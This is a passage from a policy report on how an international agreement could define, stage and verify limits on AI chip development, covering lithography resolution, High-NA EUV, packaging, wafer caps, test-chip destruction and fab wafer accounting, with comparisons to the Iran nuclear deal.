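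For packages without stacked memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, presumably because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors. The text gives no figure for 2028. The rule has also been slow to administer. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved one of the rule's deadlines from 13 April to 31 December to give designers more time to apply for approval and officials more time to process the applications.

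A definition also determines only which chips need a licence. Officials decide applications under a separate review policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed for certain chips in January 2026. An agreement between governments would need the same separation, so that its technical terms stay fixed while the parties argue about what to permit.

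### What a lithography machine can resolve

Lithography machines are easier to define because physics sets a limit on what each one can print. The formula is

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, roughly the width of the narrowest line in a tightly repeated pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 depends on the resist, the plate and the illumination, and it can't go below 0.25 when the machine prints a repeated pattern in a single exposure.

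| Machine | Wavelength | NA | R with k1 = 0.25 | R with k1 = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water between lens and wafer (immersion) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 14.3 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8.6 nm |

High-NA lines can therefore be 40% narrower, whatever the value of k1. The gain applies in both directions, so up to 2.8 times as many features could fit in the same area. TrendForce, a market research firm, repeats a claim that High-NA could make features up to 66% smaller. That figure is probably a misreading of the ratio between the two apertures, 1.67.

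The scope of a legal definition can depend on a minor technical note, such as the one that sets k1. The US list restricts machines that use 193 nm light if they can resolve 45 nm or less. An older version, reproduced in technology distributor Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, set k1 at 0.35. This gave the best immersion machines a calculated resolution of 50 nm, so they did not meet the 45 nm test. The current version sets k1 at 0.25, which gives the same machines a resolution of 35.7 nm and makes them subject to the restriction.

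The current list adds a test for overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. An immersion machine comes under the main entry if its overlay error is no more than 1.5 nm, and under a separate entry if the error is between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Overlay matters because a fab without EUV has to build fine patterns in several passes, and each pass must line up with the last.

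But the overlay a fab achieves also depends on how it uses the machine. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains that a fab can measure the pattern while it is still only in the resist. If the alignment is poor, the fab strips off the resist and prints the pattern again with corrections. This takes machine time and expensive measuring equipment, so a commercial fab avoids it where it can. A government-backed fab might accept the cost and achieve better overlay than the machine's specification.

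EUV machines need no such test, since the US list covers every machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. It therefore doesn't distinguish High-NA from ordinary EUV. An agreement that wanted to allow existing EUV machines but restrict the next generation could use the aperture:

Restrict a lithography machine if its wavelength is below 15 nm and its NA is above 0.33.

This definition is very precise. The aperture depends on the mirrors, and a fab can't turn an ordinary EUV machine into a High-NA one by replacing them. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so inspectors could start from its delivery records. The rule would also cover a prototype with an NA of 0.40, whatever its maker called it.

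The definition would still need a clause for other ways of printing fine patterns, for the same reason the Iran deal ruled out lasers and other separation methods. The US list already includes imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist like a stamp, and machines that write directly on the wafer with an electron beam.

### Where High-NA stands

High-NA has moved beyond research, though only Intel has shipped logic chips made with it in volume. Intel completed the first commercial machine at its research site in Hillsboro, Oregon, in 2024. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported that Intel was shipping some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with certain layers printed on High-NA machines. Panther Lake uses the 18A process, and Intel can now print those layers on either type of EUV machine with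 matching yields. So two wafers with the same node name, and presumably the same dimensions, may have been printed on different generations of machine. An inspector probably could not tell from the finished chip alone which machine had been used.

By September 2026, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, according to ASML (2026). That total combines machine tests, research and production, so it doesn't show how many wafers development alone required. ASML wants to sell more of these machines, so its claims about their readiness deserve some caution, but products on sale are better evidence of readiness than a laboratory result.

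Other chipmakers are further behind. TrendForce reports that SK hynix, a Korean memory manufacturer, installed a High-NA machine at a DRAM fab in September 2025 to prepare for mass production. Samsung wants to use High-NA for a 1 nm logic process around 2030, according to TrendForce (2026). TSMC has not ruled out High-NA, but TrendForce cites a report that the company will probably continue with ordinary EUV for A14.

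TSMC can do this because two exposures on an ordinary machine can replace one on a High-NA machine, though this adds steps and chances for defects. High-NA machines also have a disadvantage for large AI chips because they expose only half the usual area at a time, about 26 by 16.5 mm or 4.3 cm². An 8 cm² chip therefore needs two exposures that join precisely. Intel offers this method, called stitching, and is working with ASML and other suppliers on plates twice as long, which would remove the need for it.

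### New machines and upgrades

A fab can also upgrade the machines it already has. An upgrade might let a machine process more wafers an hour or align layers more accurately, without changing the half-pitch it can print in one exposure. A new model sometimes brings the same kind of improvement. ASML's second High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, has the same aperture as the first but processes 175 wafers an hour, 60% more, and aligns layers more accurately.

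For AI, a throughput upgrade mostly affects production, since it gives the fab more wafers of the same kind. If lithography is the bottleneck, 60% more wafers an hour from each machine could mean up to 60% more chips. An agreement that already capped wafer starts probably wouldn't need to restrict throughput upgrades. Overlay upgrades are closer to development because better alignment lets a fab make finer patterns with repeated exposures.

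The US list on the eCFR website covers equipment, software and technology designed to raise the number of wafers an hour on restricted machines by more than 1%, averaged over any period. This would catch some routine maintenance, because fixing an ordinary fault could raise throughput by more than 1%. It could also miss a large improvement made in small steps, since ten separate upgrades of 0.9% each compound to 9.4%. An agreement could prevent this by comparing each machine's throughput with its own throughput on a fixed date. Even then, a fab could get more wafers an hour without changing the machine by switching to a more sensitive resist, which needs less light.

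The list also covers additions to immersion machines that both improve resolution and reduce overlay error to 1.5 nm or less. An upgrade that improved only overlay would therefore seem to fall outside this entry, although the wider wording on specially designed components might still cover it. It would be safer for an agreement to cover additions that do either.

### Packaging

Advanced packaging combines several techniques, and each would need its own definition. An interposer is a layer, often of silicon, that connects the chips sitting side by side on it through much finer wiring than a circuit board's. Hybrid bonding joins two chips face to face. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them, so that copper pads on one chip fuse with those on the other. Hybrid bonds 9 micrometres apart allow about 12,000 connections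 per square millimetre, compared with about 600 for solder bumps spaced, for example, 40 micrometres apart. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies connected by through-silicon vias, and usually sits on the interposer beside the processor.

Nvidia's H100 and B200 show how much packaging can add. Both use closely related versions of TSMC's 5 nm-class technology, so the B200 did not need a new node. It puts two large dies in one package, where the H100 has one.

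| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large logic dies | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.99 quadrillion | 2.25 quadrillion | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Performance density | about 19 | about 22 | 1.2 |

The first three rows use Nvidia's specifications. The last two use the US formulas, with an assumed area of about 800 square millimetres for each B200 die.

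The B200 package calculates 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but it contains twice as much processor silicon, so each die is only about 14% faster. Packaging has therefore added very little to the calculations per wafer. It also lets the two dies work as one processor and provides much more memory bandwidth, which AI chips often lack. A language model producing one word at a time for a single user has to read its parameters from memory at every step. If the parameters take up 70 GB, reading them takes about 21 milliseconds at the H100's bandwidth and 9 at the B200's.

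Packaging can also raise output per wafer, by letting a designer split one large chip into smaller ones. At 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 12 good chips on a wafer of sixty 8 cm² AI chips. If the designer split each chip in two, 54 of the 120 halves would work, enough for 27 pairs if none failed during assembly. Halving the defect density would give the same gain. A limit on process improvement that ignored packaging would therefore leave a way around it.

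A general rule on packaging might read:

The restriction should cover any assembly method that joins chips with connections less than 10 micrometres apart, or that joins more than two full-size logic dies in one package.

The first half of the rule would wrongly cover phone cameras and gaming computers, because Sony has used hybrid bonding in image sensors for about ten years and AMD uses it to add memory to gaming processors. The rule would also miss the AI processor made by Cerebras, an American company that keeps almost an entire wafer in one piece and so has no separate logic dies to join. It would also miss separate packages linked by fast cables, which give some of the same benefit but use more energy.

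HBM is the exception, because it is designed to deliver high bandwidth from a small area, and that can be measured. The US list restricts memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. Each of the B200's eight stacks delivers about 1,000 GB/s from an area of very roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 9 GB/s per square millimetre. The fast memory on ordinary graphics cards delivers less than 1 GB/s per square millimetre. Because the gap is so wide, few products are likely to be disputed.

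For other packaging, the US list mostly controls tools. It covers machines for etching through-silicon vias if the machines remove silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute, keep the depth within 2% across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. It also covers software for designing several dies and their package together. These entries are precise, but many ordinary products need the same tools.

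### Hard cases

Real changes in chip technology don't correspond one-to-one with these definitions. The table shows whether three improvements to TSMC processes, and the difference between one pair of products, would count as a change under each definition. "Density" means the sample rule with a 10% margin, measured from the older process.

| Change | Name | Density | Transistor structure | Chip performance |
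|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to N2P, an improved version | Only if suffixes count | Probably not | No | Depends on the chip |
| 10 nm to the first 7 nm process, without EUV | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the chip |
| N2P to A16, which adds backside power | Yes | Borderline | No | Depends on the chip |
| Phone chip to AI chip on one process | No | No | No | Yes |

Improved versions such as N2P usually keep most of the original dimensions so that customers can reuse their designs. The gains come from small changes to materials and transistors. Iran's possible increase in the IR-4's rotor speed would similarly have improved the centrifuge without changing its name. An agreement could probably allow one such version, but several in a row might improve a process as much as a new node would.

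Repeated patterning can undermine rules about machines. TSMC's first 7 nm process, from 2018, used no EUV. Its tightest wires had a pitch of 40 nm, while a single exposure on an immersion machine can't get below about 71 nm (twice the half-pitch of 35.7 nm). Interleaving two patterns lowers the limit to about 36 nm. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC later reached the same generation without EUV. A ban on EUV would have missed both processes, but a density rule would cover them because it applies however the fab prints the pattern. The US list restricts design software for repeated patterning in an attempt to close this route.

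Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room at the front for wires that carry signals. This can make pitch a misleading measure of progress. Intel's 18A has backside power and gate-all-around transistors, while the older Intel 3 has neither. Both have a gate pitch of 50 nm, and the tightest metal pitch grew from 30 nm in Intel 3 to 32 nm in 18A. But the smallest cells shrank in height from 210 nm to 160 nm, so 31% more of them fit in the same area. 18A would therefore count as slightly less advanced than Intel 3 under a pitch limit, but more advanced under a density limit. For A16, TSMC expects a density gain of only 7% to 10% over N2P, with more of the benefit in speed and power use, so even a density limit might miss the advance.

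A process rule can't separate phone chips from AI chips, however it is worded, because TSMC can make both on the same machines with nearly the same recipes. Restricting N2's successor to slow AI would therefore also deny phones a more efficient chip. A rule on finished chips can separate the two easily, by TPP or by the 30-billion-transistor test. This was less of a problem for the Iran deal because Iran had no urgent civilian need for an IR-8.

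### A list of permitted processes

Drafters could avoid some of these problems by listing permitted processes, as the Iran deal listed permitted tests. Each chipmaker would register the processes it already had in production, with a confidential description of their density, transistor structure, wiring and packaging methods. Any process outside the register would need approval, whether it made smaller silicon transistors or transistors from carbon nanotubes, so nobody would have to predict future advances.

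The agreement would still need to define when a registered process had changed enough to become a new one. Fabs adjust their recipes all the time to reduce defects, whereas Iran had to build a physically different rotor to get from an IR-4 to an IR-6. A workable test might combine several measurements, for example:

A changed process should count as new if its density rises more than 5% above the registered figure, if its transistors use more than 10% less power at the same speed, or if its transistor structure or the side of the wafer that carries power changes.

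Comparing each change with the original registration would stop companies from dividing a large improvement into small ones. The test would cover A16 because of its backside power and A14 because of its density, but not ordinary defect reduction. The percentages are guesses, and companies would probably design improvements to stay just below them.

Of the three targets, lithography machines are the easiest to define. Wavelength and aperture are physical properties that a company can't rename or adjust, and a limit set between apertures of 0.33 and 0.55 would have no commercial machines near it. Processes are harder to define because, although density and transistor structure are measurable, the parties would have to choose where one process ends and the next begins. Packaging, apart from HBM, is the hardest because the same methods are used in cameras, gaming computers and AI chips.

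Unfortunately, the most precise definition covers High-NA EUV, which chipmakers can do without for now. If TSMC makes A14 with ordinary EUV, as that report expects, it could comply with a complete ban on High-NA and still introduce its next node on time. A High-NA limit would slow Intel more than TSMC at first, and would affect the whole industry only once repeated exposures on older machines became too expensive.

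## What a staged limit on chip development would look like

Besides defining which processes, machines and packages a limit covers, governments would have to decide how much work on them to allow. The closest text to start from is Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Most of the article concerns AI training methods, but two clauses restrict "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips", partly because more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

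An international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and open it to the body's review. They would prohibit Banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The technical body could move work between the classes, but the United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto its decisions.

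The article lets the technical body decide which of the two classes chip research belongs in, although MIRI's notes on the article describe research on better AI chip designs as banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists AI chip design only as "potentially" among the subjects to restrict and leaves the boundaries to later work.

Some of the terms are also too vague to apply. The draft calls for a more precise definition of "AI chips" in an annex and doesn't define "AI-relevant chips". Phone processors might count, since TSMC can make them on the same machines as AI chips. The meaning of "advancement" is also unclear. Halving the defects in an existing process can more than double the number of good AI chips per wafer, so under a strict reading, a fab's daily work would count as restricted research. Article VIII doesn't mention packaging or lithography machines,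 although another article restricts sales of the equipment.

The draft exempts research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, but not civilian semiconductor research. Another version of Article VIII, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has the same two hardware clauses but no exemption for uses of AI.

Neither version has stages or numerical limits. A government that put a new chip process in the Controlled class would have to monitor it, but the company could run as many wafers as it liked. A staged limit could add caps on the number of wafers.

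### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration and comes from no treaty or published proposal. Its numbers are guesses, because chipmakers keep secret how many wafers they use in development. The schedule would apply to each company and to any process not on a register of processes already in volume production. The "commission" is a body of the participating governments, like the Joint Commission in the Iran deal.

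| Stage | Permitted work | Cap | Condition for moving on | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free research | Simulation; university and company work on single transistors and small circuits | No cap on simulation; one million transistors per circuit | The company names the process and the site | National regulator, which only registers the project |
| 2. Partial runs | Separate parts of the process, such as the transistors or the lowest wiring | 200 wafers a month, none of which go through the whole process | One year, and a report on results and plans | International technical body |
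| 3. Test structures | Complete runs that make memory blocks, single transistors and wires | 100 wafers a month | One year, and wafer records that match the wafers | Commission, by majority |
| 4. Complete chips | Phone, server and AI processors | 25 wafers every three months, and 50 finished AI packages a year | Two years, and a full account of every chip | Commission, by majority |
| 5. Pilot production | Continuous production on one line at a named fab | 1,000 wafers a month | Two years, and agreement that better AI chips are acceptable | Commission, unanimously |

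Work from earlier stages could continue under its own cap. For example, a company at stage 4 could still run 100 wafers of test structures a month.

The caps would mainly slow the later work of making a process reliable. At 100 wafers a month, engineers would need 30 months to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that ruins one wafer in a thousand, compared with three months on a pilot line running 1,000 wafers a month.

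The schedule sets minimum times for the stages because a chipmaker normally moves to the next stage when its yield is good enough, and an agreement that used the same test would just follow the company's own plans. Stages 3 to 5 would take at least five years, whereas TSMC took about two and a half years to bring N2 to volume production from a memory test chip that mostly failed.

A fixed schedule could end before the danger has passed, so its last step also depends on a political decision. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Such a condition would be hard to define precisely, and any government with a veto could keep the limit in place for commercial reasons.

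Companies would also need to know how long an approval could take. When Iran redesigned its Arak reactor, the Joint Commission was meant to try to review the final design within three months, according to the EEAS. If the review ran longer, Iran could go to dispute resolution. A full wafer run also takes about three months, so a review of that length would delay each stage by roughly the time needed for one round of experiments.

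### Where free research would end

The Iran deal restricted physical prototypes but not computer modelling. Limits on chips need to start at a later stage, because a university that studies new transistors has to make some. In the schedule, a company needs outside approval to run separate parts of a process at scale, and stricter approval to join those parts into a complete process.

The one-million-transistor threshold would leave nearly all university work unrestricted. TSMC's 256-megabit memory test chip has roughly 1.6 billion transistors, more than a thousand times the threshold. The Iran deal (EEAS) has a similar rule for hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians handle radioactive material. For 15 years Iran could build cells of less than six cubic metres at certain sites, but needed the Joint Commission's approval for larger ones. A size threshold is easy to check and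 doesn't require inspectors to judge what a researcher intends.

A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a process among several universities, each working on one step, so that every project looked like ordinary academic research. But the company would still have to combine the steps, which takes full wafer runs on expensive machines. An agreement could also count projects together if the same company funded them and received the results.

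Chip design is a harder case. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Designers do this work on computers, so Article VIII would restrict the kind of activity that paragraph 43 of Annex I left unrestricted. If an agreement did not limit design, companies would have new designs ready when the limits ended, much as Iran had new centrifuge designs ready in 2019.

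One compromise would be to restrict process design kits, since designers can explore ideas without a kit but need one to finish a chip for a particular fab. Scher suggests that the companies behind the main chip design tools, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, could help limit their use to legitimate organisations doing permitted research. Under the schedule, a chipmaker might release a kit based on theoretical models at stage 2 and one based on real wafers only at stage 4. Universities could keep teaching with kits that don't describe a real process.

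Simulation may become a larger gap in the limits. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement starts. If they became equally useful in chip engineering, companies could learn more from each permitted wafer, and the same caps would delay them less.

### EUV upgrades and packaging trials

The same five stages could apply to lithography machines and packaging, with different caps. These are also illustrations.

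| Stage | Upgrade to an EUV machine | New packaging method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation of the optics and resist | Simulation of heat and mechanical stress |
| 2 | Tests of separate parts, such as a light source or mirror | Joining pieces of blank silicon |
| 3 | One machine at a research centre, printing test patterns | Joining test chips that contain only simple wiring |
| 4 | One machine in a fab | 50 packages a year with working processors and memory |
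| 5 | Five machines in one fab | 1,000 packages a month on one line |

The lithography column resembles Iran's progression from single centrifuges to small cascades. A company needs only one machine to test whether an upgrade works, but several to test whether it works consistently. Wafers printed on an upgraded machine would count towards the cap for the process under development, so that a company couldn't use machine tests to print more wafers than the cap allows.

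Packaging engineers can use blank silicon to test whether parts stay flat, whether they survive heating and how strongly they bond, but the assembled parts can't calculate anything. Testing with blank silicon is probably the nearest equivalent in chipmaking to spinning a centrifuge without uranium.

A cap of 50 working packages would still give engineers useful information. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that 99% of attachments succeed during package assembly. A package with two processor dies and eight stacks of memory needs ten attachments, so about 90% of such packages would work (0.99^10). Fifty packages contain 500 attachments, so engineers would expect about five failures at a 99% success rate and ten at 98%. With so few failures, they could probably detect a bad method but would struggle to measure small improvements.

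### How many chips a wafer cap allows

Every complete run that makes processors also makes usable products. To see how many, start with the number of chips that fit on a wafer. A common approximation is

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip, and the second allows for incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a chip of 800 square millimetres, N is about 64. The actual number depends on the shape of the chip and the space left for cutting. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) counts 72 H100s on a wafer, so 60 is a cautious round number.

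A chip of this size just fits the standard exposure field. *CATCH* (2025), a study of chip costs, gives the field as 33 by 26 mm, or 858 square millimetres.

The number of working chips per wafer is N multiplied by the yield Y, rounded down, as in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026). For a mature process, a yield of 50% is realistic. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* uses a formula known as the Murphy model with a defect density D of 0.1 per square centimetre:

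Y = [(1 − exp(−A · D)) / (A · D)]²

For an 8 cm² chip, this gives a yield of 47% if a defect anywhere on the chip is fatal. Early in development, the yield could be closer to the 4% that the simpler formula gave for 0.4 defects per square centimetre.

| Cap | Chips on the wafers | Working chips at 4% yield | Working chips at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lot of 25 wafers | 1,500 | 60 | 750 |
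| 100 wafers | 6,000 | 240 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 wafers | 60,000 | 2,400 | 30,000 |

The same wafer cap therefore allows more than 12 times as many working chips once the process improves. To keep test output small, an agreement would have to cap the number of chips as well as wafers, or lower the wafer cap as yield rose.

If each test chip were only as fast as an H100, even one lot of 750 would be about 47 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest their agreement allows. By the same calculation, 750 would need about 16 days, assuming that someone has packaged the chips with memory and connected them. They also think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about one with 1,000.

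A pilot line making 1,000 wafers of AI chips a month would yield 30,000 working chips each month. In less than four months, it could fill a 100,000-chip data centre, which Scher and colleagues counted among the largest in 2025. Five companies with such lines could together fill one every three weeks.

These amounts are small compared with ordinary production. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's supply of 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, or roughly 400,000 wafers, for their AI chips in 2025. One pilot line would add about 3% to that number. Iran's largest permitted tests would have had 12% to 13% of the capacity of its production plant. They would have left no enriched uranium behind, whereas the pilot line's chips would accumulate.

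### Destroying, disabling or counting test chips

Iran could undo the enrichment from its tests by mixing the enriched and depleted uranium back together, but a fab cannot reverse the steps that make a chip. Those steps etch material away, add films and implant ions in the silicon. The fab can polish the surface off a used wafer and reuse the silicon, but this destroys the chips.

Destroying chips after testing is the nearest equivalent, because it removes the product but lets the engineers keep what they have learned. It wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip supply puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. At that price, a lot of 25 wafers would be worth $500,000, and 1,000 wafers a month would be worth $240 million a year, or about 3% of what TSMC spent on research and development in 2025. These figures overstate the loss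 because the wafer price includes the fab's profit.

Timing is the greater difficulty. Iran's welded pipes recombined the enriched and depleted streams before anyone could collect enriched uranium, but chips have to exist as working products before engineers can test them. A 1,000-hour reliability test takes about six weeks, and customers may need samples for months to write software. During that time, a company or government could decide to keep the chips.

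An agreement could also require companies to disable chips. Manufacturers already use built-in fuses to switch off faulty parts of a chip, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could bypass the fuses. Physical damage would be easier to verify. Under Annex I, Iran had to fill the openings in the core vessel of its old Arak reactor with concrete, so that the IAEA could confirm that Iran couldn't use the vessel again. Companies could similarly drill through a chip's silicon, though this differs little from destroying the chip.

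It would be better to leave something out from the start, as the deal did with the rotors of the first IR-6s and IR-8s Iran was to make. A chipmaker could likewise make AI processors without packaging them. Engineers can test a chip's circuits while it is still on the wafer by touching its contacts with fine probes, but the chip would be of little use for AI without HBM and a package. The cap of 50 finished packages at stage 4 is meant to work this way. A government that broke the agreement would need packaging capacity to use the bare chips, but if it had a packaging line nearby, packaging them would delay it by only a few months.

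Counting the chips is the least disruptive method. Each chip would get a serial number, and the company would keep the chips in monitored storage. But this only tracks who has them, and Iran had its stored IR-2ms back in a full cascade within about two months after the research limits collapsed.

A count would also have to include failed chips, since many of them would work with the bad processing units switched off. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, or about 59 on a wafer of H100s. The simple yield formula implies that about 40 of the 72 chips would have at least one defect. But if every defect hit a separate processing unit, switching those units off would disable only 361 square millimetres, or 0.6% of the chip area on the wafer. Defects in parts with no spares would do more damage.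 Still, a company could truthfully report most of the chips on a wafer as defective and have dozens that were almost as fast as perfect ones.

The MIRI draft sensibly treats broken and surplus AI chips as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids companies to salvage their parts without permission. Under the same rule, the count at stage 4 would include all 1,500 chips in a wafer lot, whatever yield the company reported.

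None of this would be necessary at stages 2 and 3, because wafers from a partial run have no complete circuits and a memory test chip can't run an AI model. At stage 4, the best combination is probably to count every chip, package only a few and destroy the rest after the tests. At stage 5, destroying the output would defeat the purpose of a pilot line, which is to find out whether a company can make products for sale. The agreement would have to count those chips toward a production limit. Article VI of the MIRI draft would allow such a limit on the annual output of AI chips, with room to replace old ones.

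### Which civilian work would continue

Most kinds of chip don't need the newest process. Power chips, which control the electricity in cars and chargers, have to withstand high voltages, and making their transistors smaller often doesn't help. Analogue chips, which handle signals such as sound and radio, and most sensors also use older processes. The schedule would not restrict this work or improvements to any process on the register. Companies could keep reducing defects on N2 and 18A, for example. Camera sensors might need an exemption from the packaging limits, because they already use hybrid bonding.

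University research would also continue, including experiments with carbon nanotubes and designs made on TSMC's 7 nm shuttles. Academics would lose some collaborations with companies on new processes, or would have to wait for approval. They might also have to submit joint papers for review, since Scher lists pre-publication checks as one way to monitor controlled research. These limits would be much less restrictive than the Banned class in Article VIII, which would make even teaching illegal.

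The delay would mostly affect processors for phones, laptops and servers. If the schedule held back a process like A14 by two and a half years, phones would get the benefit of its lower power use that much later, and so would data centres that do no AI work.

The four AI chip designers used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, so about 88% went elsewhere. Epoch AI found that the same companies used more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of HBM memory by value. It estimated these figures from company revenues and assumptions about prices and yields, and AI's share of advanced wafers may have grown since. But the gap between wafers and the other two inputs is so large that moderate errors wouldn't close it.

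If governments wanted to slow AI hardware while doing as little harm as possible to phones and computers, they should probably start with HBM and advanced packaging. HBM is also relatively easy to define. But processors would keep improving in the meantime, and a company that had made many better ones could quickly benefit from any new packaging method once the limits ended.

### An exemption for civilian products

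Governments that restricted new processes would face pressure to exempt phones and other civilian products. The Iran deal contained a similar exemption, which let Iran use up to 348 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow to separate stable isotopes, non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry. Iran was to work with Russia and use two cascades that had never held UF6, after disconnecting them from the uranium feed pipe. It could not keep nuclear material at the site, and inspectors could visit every day.

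With those changes, the centrifuges could make isotopes but couldn't enrich uranium until Iran restored the pipework. A fab has nothing similar to remove. To switch from phone processors to AI chips, it mainly needs a different set of patterned plates for its lithography machines.

Because so many phones are sold, even a little cheating could matter. According to estimates in Epoch AI's dataset, TSMC made about 400,000 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month. Suppose an exemption allowed that many wafers a month for phone and computer chips on a new process, and the fab used 1% of them for AI chips. At a 50% yield, it would make about 40,000 working AI chips a month, more than the whole stage 5 allowance.

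Companies could also exploit the exemption without breaking it by adding more AI circuits to "server" processors, or by designing an AI chip as several small dies that each looked like an ordinary processor and joining them later. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips by their HBM and their circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, but say that designs would change. The exemption could exclude chips with connections to HBM and limit the size of each die. A ban on joining dies would be harder to justify, since ordinary server processors already combine several.

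The more serious problem is that making phone chips would give the fab most of the knowledge it needs to make AI chips. It could start selling small phone chips while the process still had too many defects for large AI chips, and would then have a strong reason to keep reducing the defects. The agreement could still keep AI chips off the line, but it would then be limiting production rather than development. If the agreement broke down, the fab could switch to AI chips in about the time it takes to make the new plates and run the wafers.

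An exemption might be more acceptable if it came late and had its own cap. For example, phone and server chips could go into volume production after stage 4, while AI chips waited for the end of stage 5. That would shorten the delay for civilian products by at least two years. The fab would also need permission for each chip design it printed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this, along with a maximum number of chips, among the limits that fab inspections could enforce. Apple, Qualcomm and other customers would then have to let inspectors see enough of an unreleased processor to confirm that it wasn't an AI chip.

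## Checking development limits inside a working fab

A large fab may start 50,000 wafers a month, while a staged limit might allow a company only 100 a month for a new process. Inspectors would have to check whether the company stayed within that limit. This would be harder than in Iran, where they could count centrifuges and track every declared rotor. Wafers travel between a fab's hundreds of closed machines in sealed boxes on overhead tracks, and many of those machines can switch processes between batches.

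Published work on verifying AI agreements deals mostly with data centres and the number of chips that fabs make. Little of it covers how to check research into new chip processes. The checks below therefore mostly adapt ordinary factory records and arms control methods. The wafer numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

### Three kinds of violation

A company could exceed the wafer limit on its declared pilot line, for example by running 300 wafers a month instead of 100. The extra wafers would need more blank silicon and machine time, and would leave records in the fab's software. Inspectors at the line, suppliers, and the engineers who service the machines could all notice.

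It could also hide restricted development inside ordinary production. A box holds 25 wafers, so 100 test wafers would fill four of the 2,000 boxes that the fab starts each month. The evidence would be in the wafers, the machine settings and the memories of a few engineers. Suppliers would probably notice nothing, because the fab's orders already vary by more than four boxes' worth of supplies.

A company or government could also develop the process at a site it never declared. Inspectors would see nothing until someone told them where to look. But the site would need very clean air, a lot of electricity, specialised machines and experienced staff, and intelligence agencies, customs officers or the staff's former colleagues might notice any of these.

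The main weakness of nuclear inspections has been undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although all the weapons programmes involved became known or ended before they produced a bomb. The stronger system that followed had no known major failures. With chips, the harder problem may be inside declared sites, because a secret fab is harder to build than a secret centrifuge plant, and four boxes of wafers are much easier to hide in a working fab than a centrifuge cascade is in a working enrichment plant.

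### Counting wafers and photomasks

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's uranium much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The same calculation works for wafers:

missing wafers = opening stock + wafers received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock

If production takes three months, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month has about 150,000 in process. Suppose it receives 50,000 in a month, ships 47,500 and scraps 1,000. It should then have 151,500, so if inspectors count 151,400, 100 wafers are missing. Wafers are whole objects with serial numbers, so their account should balance exactly, unlike uranium accounts, which never do because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error.

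The easiest way to cheat would be to use wafers not meant to become products. Fabs run many of these to check machines, and reuse them. Engineers could experiment on them and report the work as a machine check, so the account has to include these wafers. The fab could also report test wafers as broken, so inspectors would need to see the pieces, as with Iran's broken rotors.

A wafer account reveals a fab's output and how many wafers it scraps, which competitors would like to know. It doesn't reveal what share of the chips on each wafer work.

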